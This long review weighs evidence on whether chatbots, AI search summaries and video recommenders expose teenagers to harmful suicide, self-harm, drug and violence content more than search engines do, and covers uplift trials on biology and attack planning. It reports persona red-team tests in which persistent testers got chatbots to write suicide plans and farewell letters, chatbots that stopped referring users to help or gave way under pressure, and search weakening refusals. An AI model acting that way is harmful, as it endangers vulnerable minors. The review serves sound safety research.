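No one seems to have repeated the pair with current search engines and chatbots. For chatbots, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) come closest in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*. In spring 2023 they asked three chatbots about a suicidal friend, because teenagers often describe their own troubles as a friend's. They asked again in summer 2024, with two extra questions and more chatbots. ChatGPT's answers grew from 500 words in total to 2,198, only partly because of the extra questions. In 2023 only Bing's chatbot gave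 the number of the main American crisis line, but by 2024 the chatbots emphasised it.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 audit, in which ChatGPT never gave a crisis line. The most likely reason is that chatbots respond differently to a worried friend asking for help than to someone who types a bare phrase about a method, although the chatbots may also have changed between spring and summer. Campbell and colleagues did not ask for dangerous information or test a search engine, and a RAND test of thirty suicide questions also covered only chatbots. The evidence that chatbots return less harmful content than search engines therefore comes largely from two small audits of systems that have since changed.

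### Video sites supply answers to questions nobody asked

In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) compared scrolling with searching to measure how much harmful material video sites recommend to young users. They set up 20 accounts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, with stated ages of 13 or 18, and watched each short video for about 20 seconds without liking or commenting. On some accounts they only scrolled, while on others, on YouTube and TikTok, they also searched for set words. YouTube asked for a parent's supervision of the younger accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive settings.

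YouTube recommended harmful videos 15% of the time to 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled. That was nearly twice the share for 13-year-old accounts that also searched (8%) and for 18-year-old accounts that only scrolled (about 8%). The first harmful video appeared after three minutes on average. On TikTok, about 8% of the videos shown to the younger accounts were harmful, whether or not the accounts searched. On Instagram, where the researchers tested only scrolling, the share for the younger accounts was 14%.

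These figures need some discounting because there were only two accounts for each combination of site, age and behaviour, and recommendations vary a lot between accounts. The definition of harm was also very broad, covering hate speech, scams, misinformation and sexual themes as well as self-harm. The category that included self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous challenges made up about 5.5% of the videos on the younger YouTube accounts that scrolled. Eltaher and colleagues rated nearly all of these videos low severity, a label they often gave to jokes and parodies. They rated none high severity, so an ordinary new account did not lead a 13-year-old straight to instructions for self-harm.

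Recommendations are very different for an account that has already shown an interest in a risky subject. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity that campaigns for stricter social media rules, tested TikTok and Instagram with accounts registered to a 15-year-old British girl (*Pervasive-by-design*, 2025). Its researchers spent several months looking at posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, then watched 642 recommended videos in May and June 2025. They judged 96% of TikTok's recommendations and 97% of Instagram's to be potentially harmful.

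The charity's definition included videos about hopelessness and misery that might do little damage individually but could be harmful in large numbers. The charity also says that the accounts did not imitate a typical teenager. The test still shows how strongly the recommenders responded to interest in the subject. In this test, TikTok's feed brought up worse material than a deliberate search did. Videos that promoted suicide and self-harm were about three times as common in the feed as among the most popular posts under related hashtags, and videos that mentioned methods were about eight times as common.

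A 2023 Amnesty International test, which Eltaher and colleagues summarise, falls between these extremes. It used 40 TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13. On the accounts that showed an interest in mental health, nearly half the videos were potentially harmful within five or six hours. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), based on manual and automated tests, concludes that TikTok's feed was still drawing teenage accounts into harmful material two years later.

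TikTok has also added AI-generated search prompts that appear while a user watches a video. In the Molly Rose Foundation's test, these prompts often suggested extreme material about suicide and self-harm. Like a chatbot's offer of more information, they save the user from having to think of the next question.

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) surveyed 1,897 British 13- to 17-year-olds about what they had actually seen, shortly before new child-safety rules took effect in July 2025. In the previous week, 37% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on social media. The share was 17% for self-harm, 12% for eating disorders and 10% for suicide. Over half of those who had seen potentially harmful content had seen it in a recommender feed.

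Among teenagers who spent between half an hour and two hours on a site, 31% of TikTok users reported high-risk content, compared with 11% of YouTube users. But YouTube did worst in the test by Eltaher and colleagues, probably in part because they counted many other kinds of harm.

These studies complicate the baseline in the equation for added harm, *z*, which is the risk to a minor who neither searches nor asks a chatbot. Many of these minors watch TikTok, where they may still be shown harmful videos. If a chatbot replaces an evening of recommended videos about despair, it might reduce the risk even when some of its answers are poor. But a minor might equally watch the videos and then ask a chatbot for details about a subject the feed raised. We can't tell from the audits which is more common.

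### Does seeing such videos cause harm?

The best-known case is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017, and the foundation is named after her. According to evidence at her inquest, she had seen about 2,000 harmful items on Instagram alone in the months before she died. In 2022 the coroner found that such content had played a "more than minimal" part in her death. This finding concerns one case, so it doesn't show how often such videos harm the teenagers who watch them.

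Wider figures are harder to interpret. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, researchers who studied suicides among British 10- to 19-year-olds found a record of suicide-related internet use in 24% of cases. But teenagers may look for such material because they are already suicidal, and without a comparison group of similar teenagers who survived, the figure doesn't show whether the material contributed to the deaths. The same problem affects the foundation's survey, which found that 68% of teenagers with low wellbeing had seen high-risk content, compared with 20% of those with high wellbeing. The content may have made some of them unhappy, but recommendation systems also respond to what unhappy teenagers watch.

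A study that questioned the same young adults twice provides stronger evidence. The foundation reports that a third of the participants had harmed themselves in the same or a similar way after seeing self-harm on Instagram. This comes closer to showing that the images caused self-harm, because it concerns what people did after seeing them. However, it relies on the participants' own accounts, and some might have harmed themselves anyway.

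The foundation also cites a 2023 systematic review on self-harm images. The review found mostly harmful effects and some protective ones, but the strength of any causal link remained unclear. It is probably the best single guide because it draws on many studies, and it suggests that the images likely cause some harm.

Searching can also lead to help. Borge and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which those who had searched for suicide-related topics were more likely to have visited sites offering support.

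Most of this research concerns images, repeated exposure and contact with other people who share the behaviour. A text conversation with a chatbot involves little of that, so it does not necessarily carry the same risks as a video feed.

### When a chatbot searches the web

Web search could make chatbots in general more dangerous by adding links to harmful pages to a good answer, as happened with Copilot. It could also make a model more likely to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

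Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found signs of this second effect. They gave five language models harmful requests without outside sources, with access to Wikipedia, and with live web search. On one set of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model tested, refused 75% of the time without outside sources, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the software that ran the search. When the researchers added instructions to consider safety before searching and answering, refusals with web search rose to 73% and 68% respectively. They nonetheless concluded that instructions alone could not solve the problem across the models they tested.

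A model that doesn't refuse a dangerous request may respond with a warning or a safer alternative, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) measured harmful answers more directly by giving several models 313 harmful instructions and having another model judge the answers. In the most striking case, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.9% without search to 11.2% with it.

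That sixfold rise came from one small open model searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where dangerous material is much rarer than on the live web. Another small model's share of harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 27.3% with search. But the largest model tested barely changed, with 8.8% of its answers harmful without search and 7.9% with it. The result shows that search can weaken a model's refusals, but not that it makes every chatbot six times as dangerous.

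Zhan and colleagues offer a possible explanation: a model may begin a search for a harmless reason, such as finding out what the law says about a crime, but then it tends to summarise the documents it retrieves faithfully, including details it would otherwise have left out. Harmful answers were most common when the model had written an unsafe search query, and removing unsafe documents afterwards hardly reduced them. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even pages warning against an act raised models' compliance with harmful requests by 25% on average.

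The problem seems fixable. When Zhan and colleagues retrained a model to write safe queries as well as safe answers, its rate of harmful answers on the same 313 instructions fell to 0.2%, compared with 36.3% after training that rewarded only correct answers. The retrained model remained about as good at answering factual questions. Training a chatbot only to search well may make it more dangerous, but a company can train it to search both well and safely.

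These experiments all took their requests from general collections of harmful instructions, many of them about crime, rather than from teenagers' questions. Most of the models tested were also much weaker than the ones teenagers use now. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that testing a chatbot with search turned off may underestimate its risk with search turned on.

### AI summaries in search results

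An AI summary at the top of a search page combines both formats. In the Common Sense Media survey, more American children had used these summaries than had used chatbots. There seems to be no published audit of how Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode respond to minors' questions about self-harm, drugs or dieting.

Copilot in early 2024 is the nearest substitute, since it gave a summary with links and people could open it from a search engine. Its responses suggest that an auditor should check the text and the links separately, because a careful summary can appear above a link to a dangerous page. A summary could also push a crisis line down the page or leave it out. Copilot gave a crisis line in 7 of its 30 responses, while Bing had shown one in 7 of 20 searches in 2021, even though half of those searches were in Spanish, for which help rarely appeared. These numbers are too small to prove much.

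The effect of a summary should be easier to measure than the effect of a chatbot. An auditor could run the same queries on the same day, from the same teenage account, and record the results with and without the summary. This would avoid the differences in year, wording and unit that make the two suicide audits hard to compare.

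## What happens when testers pose as teenagers and keep the conversation going?

In the two suicide audits, each conversation ended after one question. In July 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as three invented 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours as each one.

CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT using three teenage characters. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a free account with a stated age of 13 and a US location. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each character, based on what is known about teenagers with these problems, and improvised between prompts. They accepted ChatGPT's offers to provide more when they thought the result might be harmful, and they did not treat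 a refusal as final.

Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave Bridget advice about injuring herself and Brad a personal plan for getting drunk. It gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet after 20 minutes. It gave Bridget a suicide plan after 65 minutes and farewell letters after 72.

Three conversations can't show how often this happens, so the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it questions. They read all 1,200 responses and labelled 638 (53%) harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for alcohol and drugs, and 66% for eating disorders. Of the harmful responses, 297 (47%) also offered a follow-up.

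### How much could a search engine have supplied?

Most of the 60 prompts asked for general information, such as what certain drugs do, how people hurt themselves or where particular online communities gather. Search engines return much of this, especially to people who know the coded terms. The "already online" argument is strongest for these prompts, and any harm ChatGPT added would have come mainly from the convenience or tone of its answers.

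Sophie and Brad could have found most of the information in the plans with a search engine, such as extreme diets posted by strangers and general material about how alcohol affects people of different sizes. But they would have had to combine and tailor it themselves.

About half a dozen of the prompts asked ChatGPT to create or alter something, such as a poem or post in the style of communities that romanticise self-injury. A search engine can find posts like these by other people, but not personal letters like Bridget's. None of the 60 set prompts asked for a farewell letter, so the letters came from the improvised part of the conversation and don't count towards the 53%, the study's best-known figure. CCDH did not publish separate rates for information, plans and new writing. Without those, or a search-engine comparison, the study can't show what share of the 638 answers a teenager could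 have found anyway.

### How far to trust the 53%

CCDH campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, and its own staff decided which answers were harmful. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but CCDH doesn't report how often they agreed. In the Ofcom study of search results, coders often disagreed about similar material. CCDH also defined harm broadly. An answer could count as harmful even if it opened with a warning and a crisis line, and unlike the 2021 search audit, CCDH did not exempt safety information.

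Still, there is little reason to doubt that ChatGPT wrote what CCDH reported. The group published its prompts and long extracts from the answers, and O'Brien and Ortutay report that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that it trains ChatGPT to direct people with harmful thoughts to a professional or loved one, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress.

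The 53% figure is less reliable than a percentage based on 1,200 responses would normally be. Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful response through the API, and those 36 did so in about 89% of their 720 responses. The result depended almost entirely on the question, so repeating each one 20 times added little information. CCDH also chose the questions by hand, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often a real teenager gets a harmful answer. Even if it had picked them at random from everything troubled teenagers ask, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, instead of the 3 points for 1,200 independent answers.

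Chatbots responded differently to milder questions. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, invented adolescents asked two chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. Even when one adolescent repeatedly asked how to lose weight fast, the chatbots sympathised and explained why drastic action was a bad idea at that age. But they rarely asked for more context. Several of Sophie's prompts asked outright for an extreme plan.

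The large run is also weaker evidence about 13-year-olds than the three conversations are. CCDH does not report giving the model an age in that run, and only one of the 60 prompts included an age, although others mentioned school or parents.

### The app and the API

The 53% comes from the API, but teenagers mostly use ChatGPT through its app or website, where the company can add its own instructions and filters. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two channels for five companies' models in early 2026. They asked 30 questions about suicide 100 times each through both channels, and a language model classified whether each of the 30,000 responses answered the question directly.

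The consumer versions gave direct answers 62% of the time and the APIs 77%. On the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the figures were 4.6% and 24.8%. An audit through an API may therefore considerably overstate how willing a chatbot is to answer a teenager.

For ChatGPT, the gap was small, with statistically adjusted rates of about 62% in the consumer version and 66% through the API. Which version answered more often depended on the level of risk. On the six most dangerous questions, ChatGPT gave a direct answer 35 times out of 600 in the consumer version and once out of 600 through the API. On the next five, it did so 203 times out of 500 in the consumer version and 307 times through the API. Overall, Gemini answered slightly more often in its consumer version.

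CCDH's own check also suggested that the API had not exaggerated the problem. In the recorded conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful response, compared with 36 that did so at least once through the API. The comparison is imperfect because testers in the app could build on earlier conversation and persist after a refusal, while each prompt was sent to the API 20 times, giving it more chances to produce a harmful response. Cantor and colleagues don't settle the matter for 2025 either, because they tested a later model, with single questions and no stated age. The answers they counted as direct also aren't always harmful, and include giving a crisis line to someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts. But on present evidence, the use of the API is a weaker objection to the 53% figure than the choice of questions.

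### Offers to continue

Some of the follow-up offers that CCDH recorded could have led a teenager to a subject they had not asked about. In one reply, ChatGPT offered to help the user judge sellers of an intoxicating product. But the 47% figure includes every follow-up to a harmful answer, whatever it offered, and some follow-ups offered something safer. In a later CCDH test, reported in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, ChatGPT wrote a very restrictive diet, warned against it and offered to write a more moderate plan instead.

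CCDH repeated part of its test after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It judged 63 of the new model's 120 responses harmful, according to Futurism. That is 53%, compared with 43% for the older model, according to slides from a talk CCDH gave for Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme. If both models answered 120 times, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous.

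GPT-5 ended 99% of its responses with a follow-up offer, compared with 9% for the older model, a difference far too large to be chance. The older model's 9% is hard to reconcile with the 47% in the earlier study, which counted only harmful responses and may have used a different version of the model. Persona tests can't show how often teenagers accept such offers, because the testers decide when to accept.

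### Telling the chatbot that the user is a teenager

SAFE-Teen, the evaluation with simulated teenagers, is much larger. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, again through APIs. In each conversation, a language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, following one of 106 scenarios written by clinicians. Another model scored the chatbot against 22 criteria. The researchers tested each scenario both without added instructions and with instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, refuse harmful requests and encourage support from other people.

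The failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. Without them, it ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates overstate how often chatbots failed in individual conversations, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed it in any version of a scenario. Without the instructions, the failure rate was about 20% in versions where the teenager accepted outside help and about 24% in versions where the teenager declined it.

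Most of the criteria have little to do with dangerous information. For example, a chatbot could fail by offering a diagnosis, encouraging the teenager to depend on it or not asking about safety. The same models became much safer when told that the user was a teenager and how to treat one. On the most relevant criterion, help with substance misuse, these instructions cut failures from 56% to 22%. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stating the user's age and how much from the other instructions. If a child claims to be an adult, the chatbot might not be given the child's real age or the instructions for treating teenagers.

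The instructions made almost no difference to some other failures. With or without them, the chatbots responded inadequately about three-quarters of the time when self-harm came up, and they did no better on indirect signs of suicide risk. A search engine would do no better on many of these criteria, because it doesn't check whether the user is safe. The failure rates therefore measure how often chatbots fall short of what clinicians would want, not whether they do worse than a search engine.

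The automated scoring also adds uncertainty. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations, and the scoring model matched their majority view 91% of the time. But most of those judgements concerned whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement was only moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect) on how well the chatbot had responded.

### Companion apps and general chatbots

Companion apps, which offer the user a friend, partner or invented character to talk to, did much worse than most general chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products, so the doubts about APIs don't apply. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They created six characters, two of them teenagers, and wrote one version of each who was thinking about suicide and another who was planning it.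 A language model played the characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns, and another model checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including giving methods, shaming the user and acting as a substitute for professional care.

| System | Type | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | Companion | 86.7% |
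| Character.AI, best-friend character | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 10.0% |

The two safest systems still behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. With the teenage characters who were thinking about suicide, the companion apps averaged 10.6 instances of harmful behavior per conversation and the general chatbots averaged 4.2. The general chatbots' average includes Grok's poor results.

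The systems' results changed in different directions when the characters went from thinking about suicide to planning it. GPT-5.5's rate in the table fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average count rose from 6 to 18. In 71% of the companion apps' planning conversations, the app glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave harmful details. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm.

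The exact percentages could be off by some points. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking the scoring model's labels on conversations against human judgements. The model also came from OpenAI, which makes one of the products near the bottom of the table. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Replika and GPT-5.5.

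An earlier study with human scorers found a similar divide. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, presented 25 chatbots with three adolescent emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. They rated 25 of the 30 conversations with general chatbots as appropriate, compared with 10 of the 45 with companion chatbots. The general chatbots referred the teenager to a specific source of help 73% of the time, and the companions 11%.

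A chatbot that presents itself as a therapist isn't necessarily safe either. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) put six very bad ideas from invented teenagers to ten chatbots. The eight therapist chatbots endorsed a quarter of the ideas, and the two companion chatbots endorsed 58%. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but when a depressed girl indirectly expressed a wish to die, three missed her meaning and supported the wish.

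Whether a chatbot is safer than search depends a lot on the type of chatbot. A suicidal teenager could easily be safer asking a careful general chatbot than opening several pages from a search engine, but this seems much less likely with a companion app that glorifies her plan.

### After the user turns down help

Many people in distress turn down help when someone first suggests it, though companies often cite crisis lines as evidence that their chatbots respond safely. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to such refusals across 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

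Every conversation included a referral to outside help, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

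It isn't obvious which behaviour is better. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked about safety once the subject changed. A trained volunteer would probably ask why the person didn't want help, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help did so. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

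The script did not give the user's age, but SAFE-Teen found a similar pattern with simulated teenagers. Without the added instructions, chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined outside help than when the teenager accepted it. With the instructions, the difference was only 1.6 points. Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the chatbots produced before replying. When a chatbot recognized a risk but deliberately skipped or postponed a step such as suggesting an adult, it was almost always because the teenager had already said no.

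None of these replies gives a teenager anything dangerous to act on, so they concern how well chatbots protect teenagers. A chatbot that offers a crisis line once and then acts as a confidant may help her no more than a search engine that shows the same number at the top of the page, and it may make her less inclined to tell anyone else.

### Questions about violence

CCDH ran another test with CNN in November and December 2025, this time on violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and used ten popular chatbots. Their messages included hints of hatred or distress. According to Voronoi's *Research*, the testers classified each response as giving information that could support an attack, refusing, or giving nothing usable.

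Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

Much of the help concerned weapons and locations, including maps, which search engines and map sites also supply, so the test shows little about whether the chatbots provided new information. But most of them answered after the user had given signs of wanting to hurt people, a warning that a search engine would rarely receive. CCDH again did the scoring and tested no search engine, so the results can't show whether a violent teenager would have known less without a chatbot.

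### Do answers get worse as the conversation goes on?

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Vilcarino that the longer a single chat continues, the harder it is for a company to maintain guardrails. The times reported in Fake Friend seem consistent with this, since the suicide plan and the letters came after more than an hour. But the testers chose when to make each request, and the first harmful answers came after only two minutes.

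The best evidence comes from SAFE-Teen, because Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot had set a limit and gave the copies different endings. In one, the teenager accepted the limit, and in another they objected and kept asking. The copies were identical up to that point, so apart from chance variation, the difference in what followed must come from the teenager's reaction. Without the added instructions, objecting raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and 9.7 points on advice about medication. With the instructions, the increases were 4.0 and 7.7 points.

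A search engine, by contrast, returns much the same results however annoyed the user gets, although she can try different words. The experiment shows that pressure weakens a chatbot's limits, but not that a longer conversation does. To test length, researchers would need to make the same request to the same chatbot at the start of a conversation and again after 20 friendly exchanges, which none of these studies did. Liao and colleagues used separate conversations for thinking and planning, so the rise in harm between them reflects a more severe crisis rather than a longer chat.

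Newer models do better in some respects but not in others. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* concludes that they respond much better than earlier versions when a simulated teenager says outright that they want to die. But Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. Nobody seems to have tested the models that teenagers use now with CCDH's 60 prompts, and the GPT-4o results are too old to show how those models would respond. GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate in SAFE-Teen suggests that a current model can do far better than the average, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, did worst.

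All of these teenagers were invented, and their conversations ended within two hours or a few dozen messages, while a real teenager may return to the same chatbot for months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, another review, cites a survey of 3,466 real American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The figure depends on what the adolescents remembered and how they understood "encouraged", and some may have counted a chatbot's clumsy attempt at sympathy. Even so, it is high enough that the behaviour in the persona tests is unlikely to have occurred only because testers tried to provoke it.

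## Does a chatbot make novices more capable than the internet alone?

An audit records what a chatbot writes, but it can't show whether reading the answer enables someone to do something they could not have done with a search engine. Researchers have measured this directly in *uplift trials*, mostly on tasks related to biological weapons, because governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an amateur cause mass deaths. There seems to be no published uplift trial with minors, so any conclusions about them have to be drawn from trials of adults doing much harder tasks.

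### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people who know little about a subject and set them all the same task. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group may use only the internet, and the other may also use a chatbot. Random assignment tends to even out differences between the groups, such as skill with computers or interest in the task, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the chatbot.

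The people who score the work do so without knowing which group produced it. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, since there is no convincing placebo, and this could affect how hard they try. In the more careful trials, researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, which stops them from choosing a more striking one after seeing the results.

The internet-only group is the baseline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues in an account of its own trials that chatbots should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether people worked well with the chatbot or merely handed in what it wrote.

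A trial that finds no statistically significant difference can still have missed a real effect of the chatbot. The effects it can rule out depend on its *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If that range runs from halving the success rate to tripling it, the trial has ruled out a tenfold gain but has not shown that the chatbot is useless. The range is wide when few people take part or when almost everyone fails.

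Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide beforehand how large a gain would be dangerous, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If no gain appears, the researchers should run an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data exclude a gain of that size.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two trials. In 2024, RAND had people plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of those with and without a chatbot. OpenAI ran a related exercise with 100 people and found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, which was small enough to be due to chance.

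### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 adults with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had to complete five biological tasks with no teaching except safety training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 people had only the internet, while 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Two couriers collected and mixed the two groups' samples before other staff tested them.

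The main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks at the core of the workflow. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. If the chatbots had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would still have occurred about three times in four (P = 0.759).

This result does not rule out a large effect in either direction, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 (chatbots cut success by about three-quarters) to 2.62 (chatbots more than doubled it). The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, but the work proved far harder than they expected. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

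The chatbot group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The chatbot group also completed that task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbot access multiplied a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, to make up for the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that fell short of statistical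 significance.

The chatbots probably helped a little, mainly with getting started. The chatbot group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to request the wrong ones. On one of the harder tasks, the models often made mistakes that a novice could not spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, the chatbot group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

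Before the results came out, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected much more, predicting success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration and blind testing made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

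### Larger gains on a screen

Gains have been much larger on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the researchers worked for Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data and tests, or for SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics.

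In the study, chatbot access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold, though most of their answers were still wrong. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of success rates.

The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background worked on six of the eight problem sets, alternating between tasks with and without chatbots, so much of the result depends on how those ten performed. Another 47 people, who had technical training and could program, worked on the other two. Some participants had tested language models before.

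Chatbot users did better than the internet group on seven of the eight problem sets. On the eighth, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and the chatbot group scored 53% to the internet group's 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the chatbot's advantage, because nobody had to find it. If so, much of the advantage on the other sets came from finding and combining material, which supports the view that *synthesis* matters even when every fact is public. But this was one problem set, the models were not given the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

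The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar figure. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked people without expertise to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a chatbot as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This figure is also an odds ratio. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that chatbots made success "almost five times more likely", which would be close to true only if success without them was rare. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean a success rate of about 67% in the chatbot group, a little over twice as high.

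Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard practical laboratory tasks when they had a chatbot. This doesn't necessarily contradict Active Site's result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with and without chatbots. Showing that chatbots made novices more capable requires comparing the two groups.

### Written plans for attacks

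*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of 527 teams that was more closely related to violence. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon. Each team wrote a plan for a mass-casualty attack with one of four types of weapon, except in the nuclear scenario, where the plan was to smuggle material. The participants had some basic education but no expertise. They played a fictional attacker whose life and motives the researchers had described, in most scenarios a man acting alone on a small budget.

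The researchers divided the teams into three groups. One planned with only a search engine, and another used a model from the start. The third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore test separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one they already had. Experts in the science and in terrorism or policing then scored each plan without knowing whether the team had used the model.

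Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. The uplift met that standard for one of the four types of weapon. For another, the model improved the practical side of revised plans by nearly enough to count, but not their scientific quality. For at least one type, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans.

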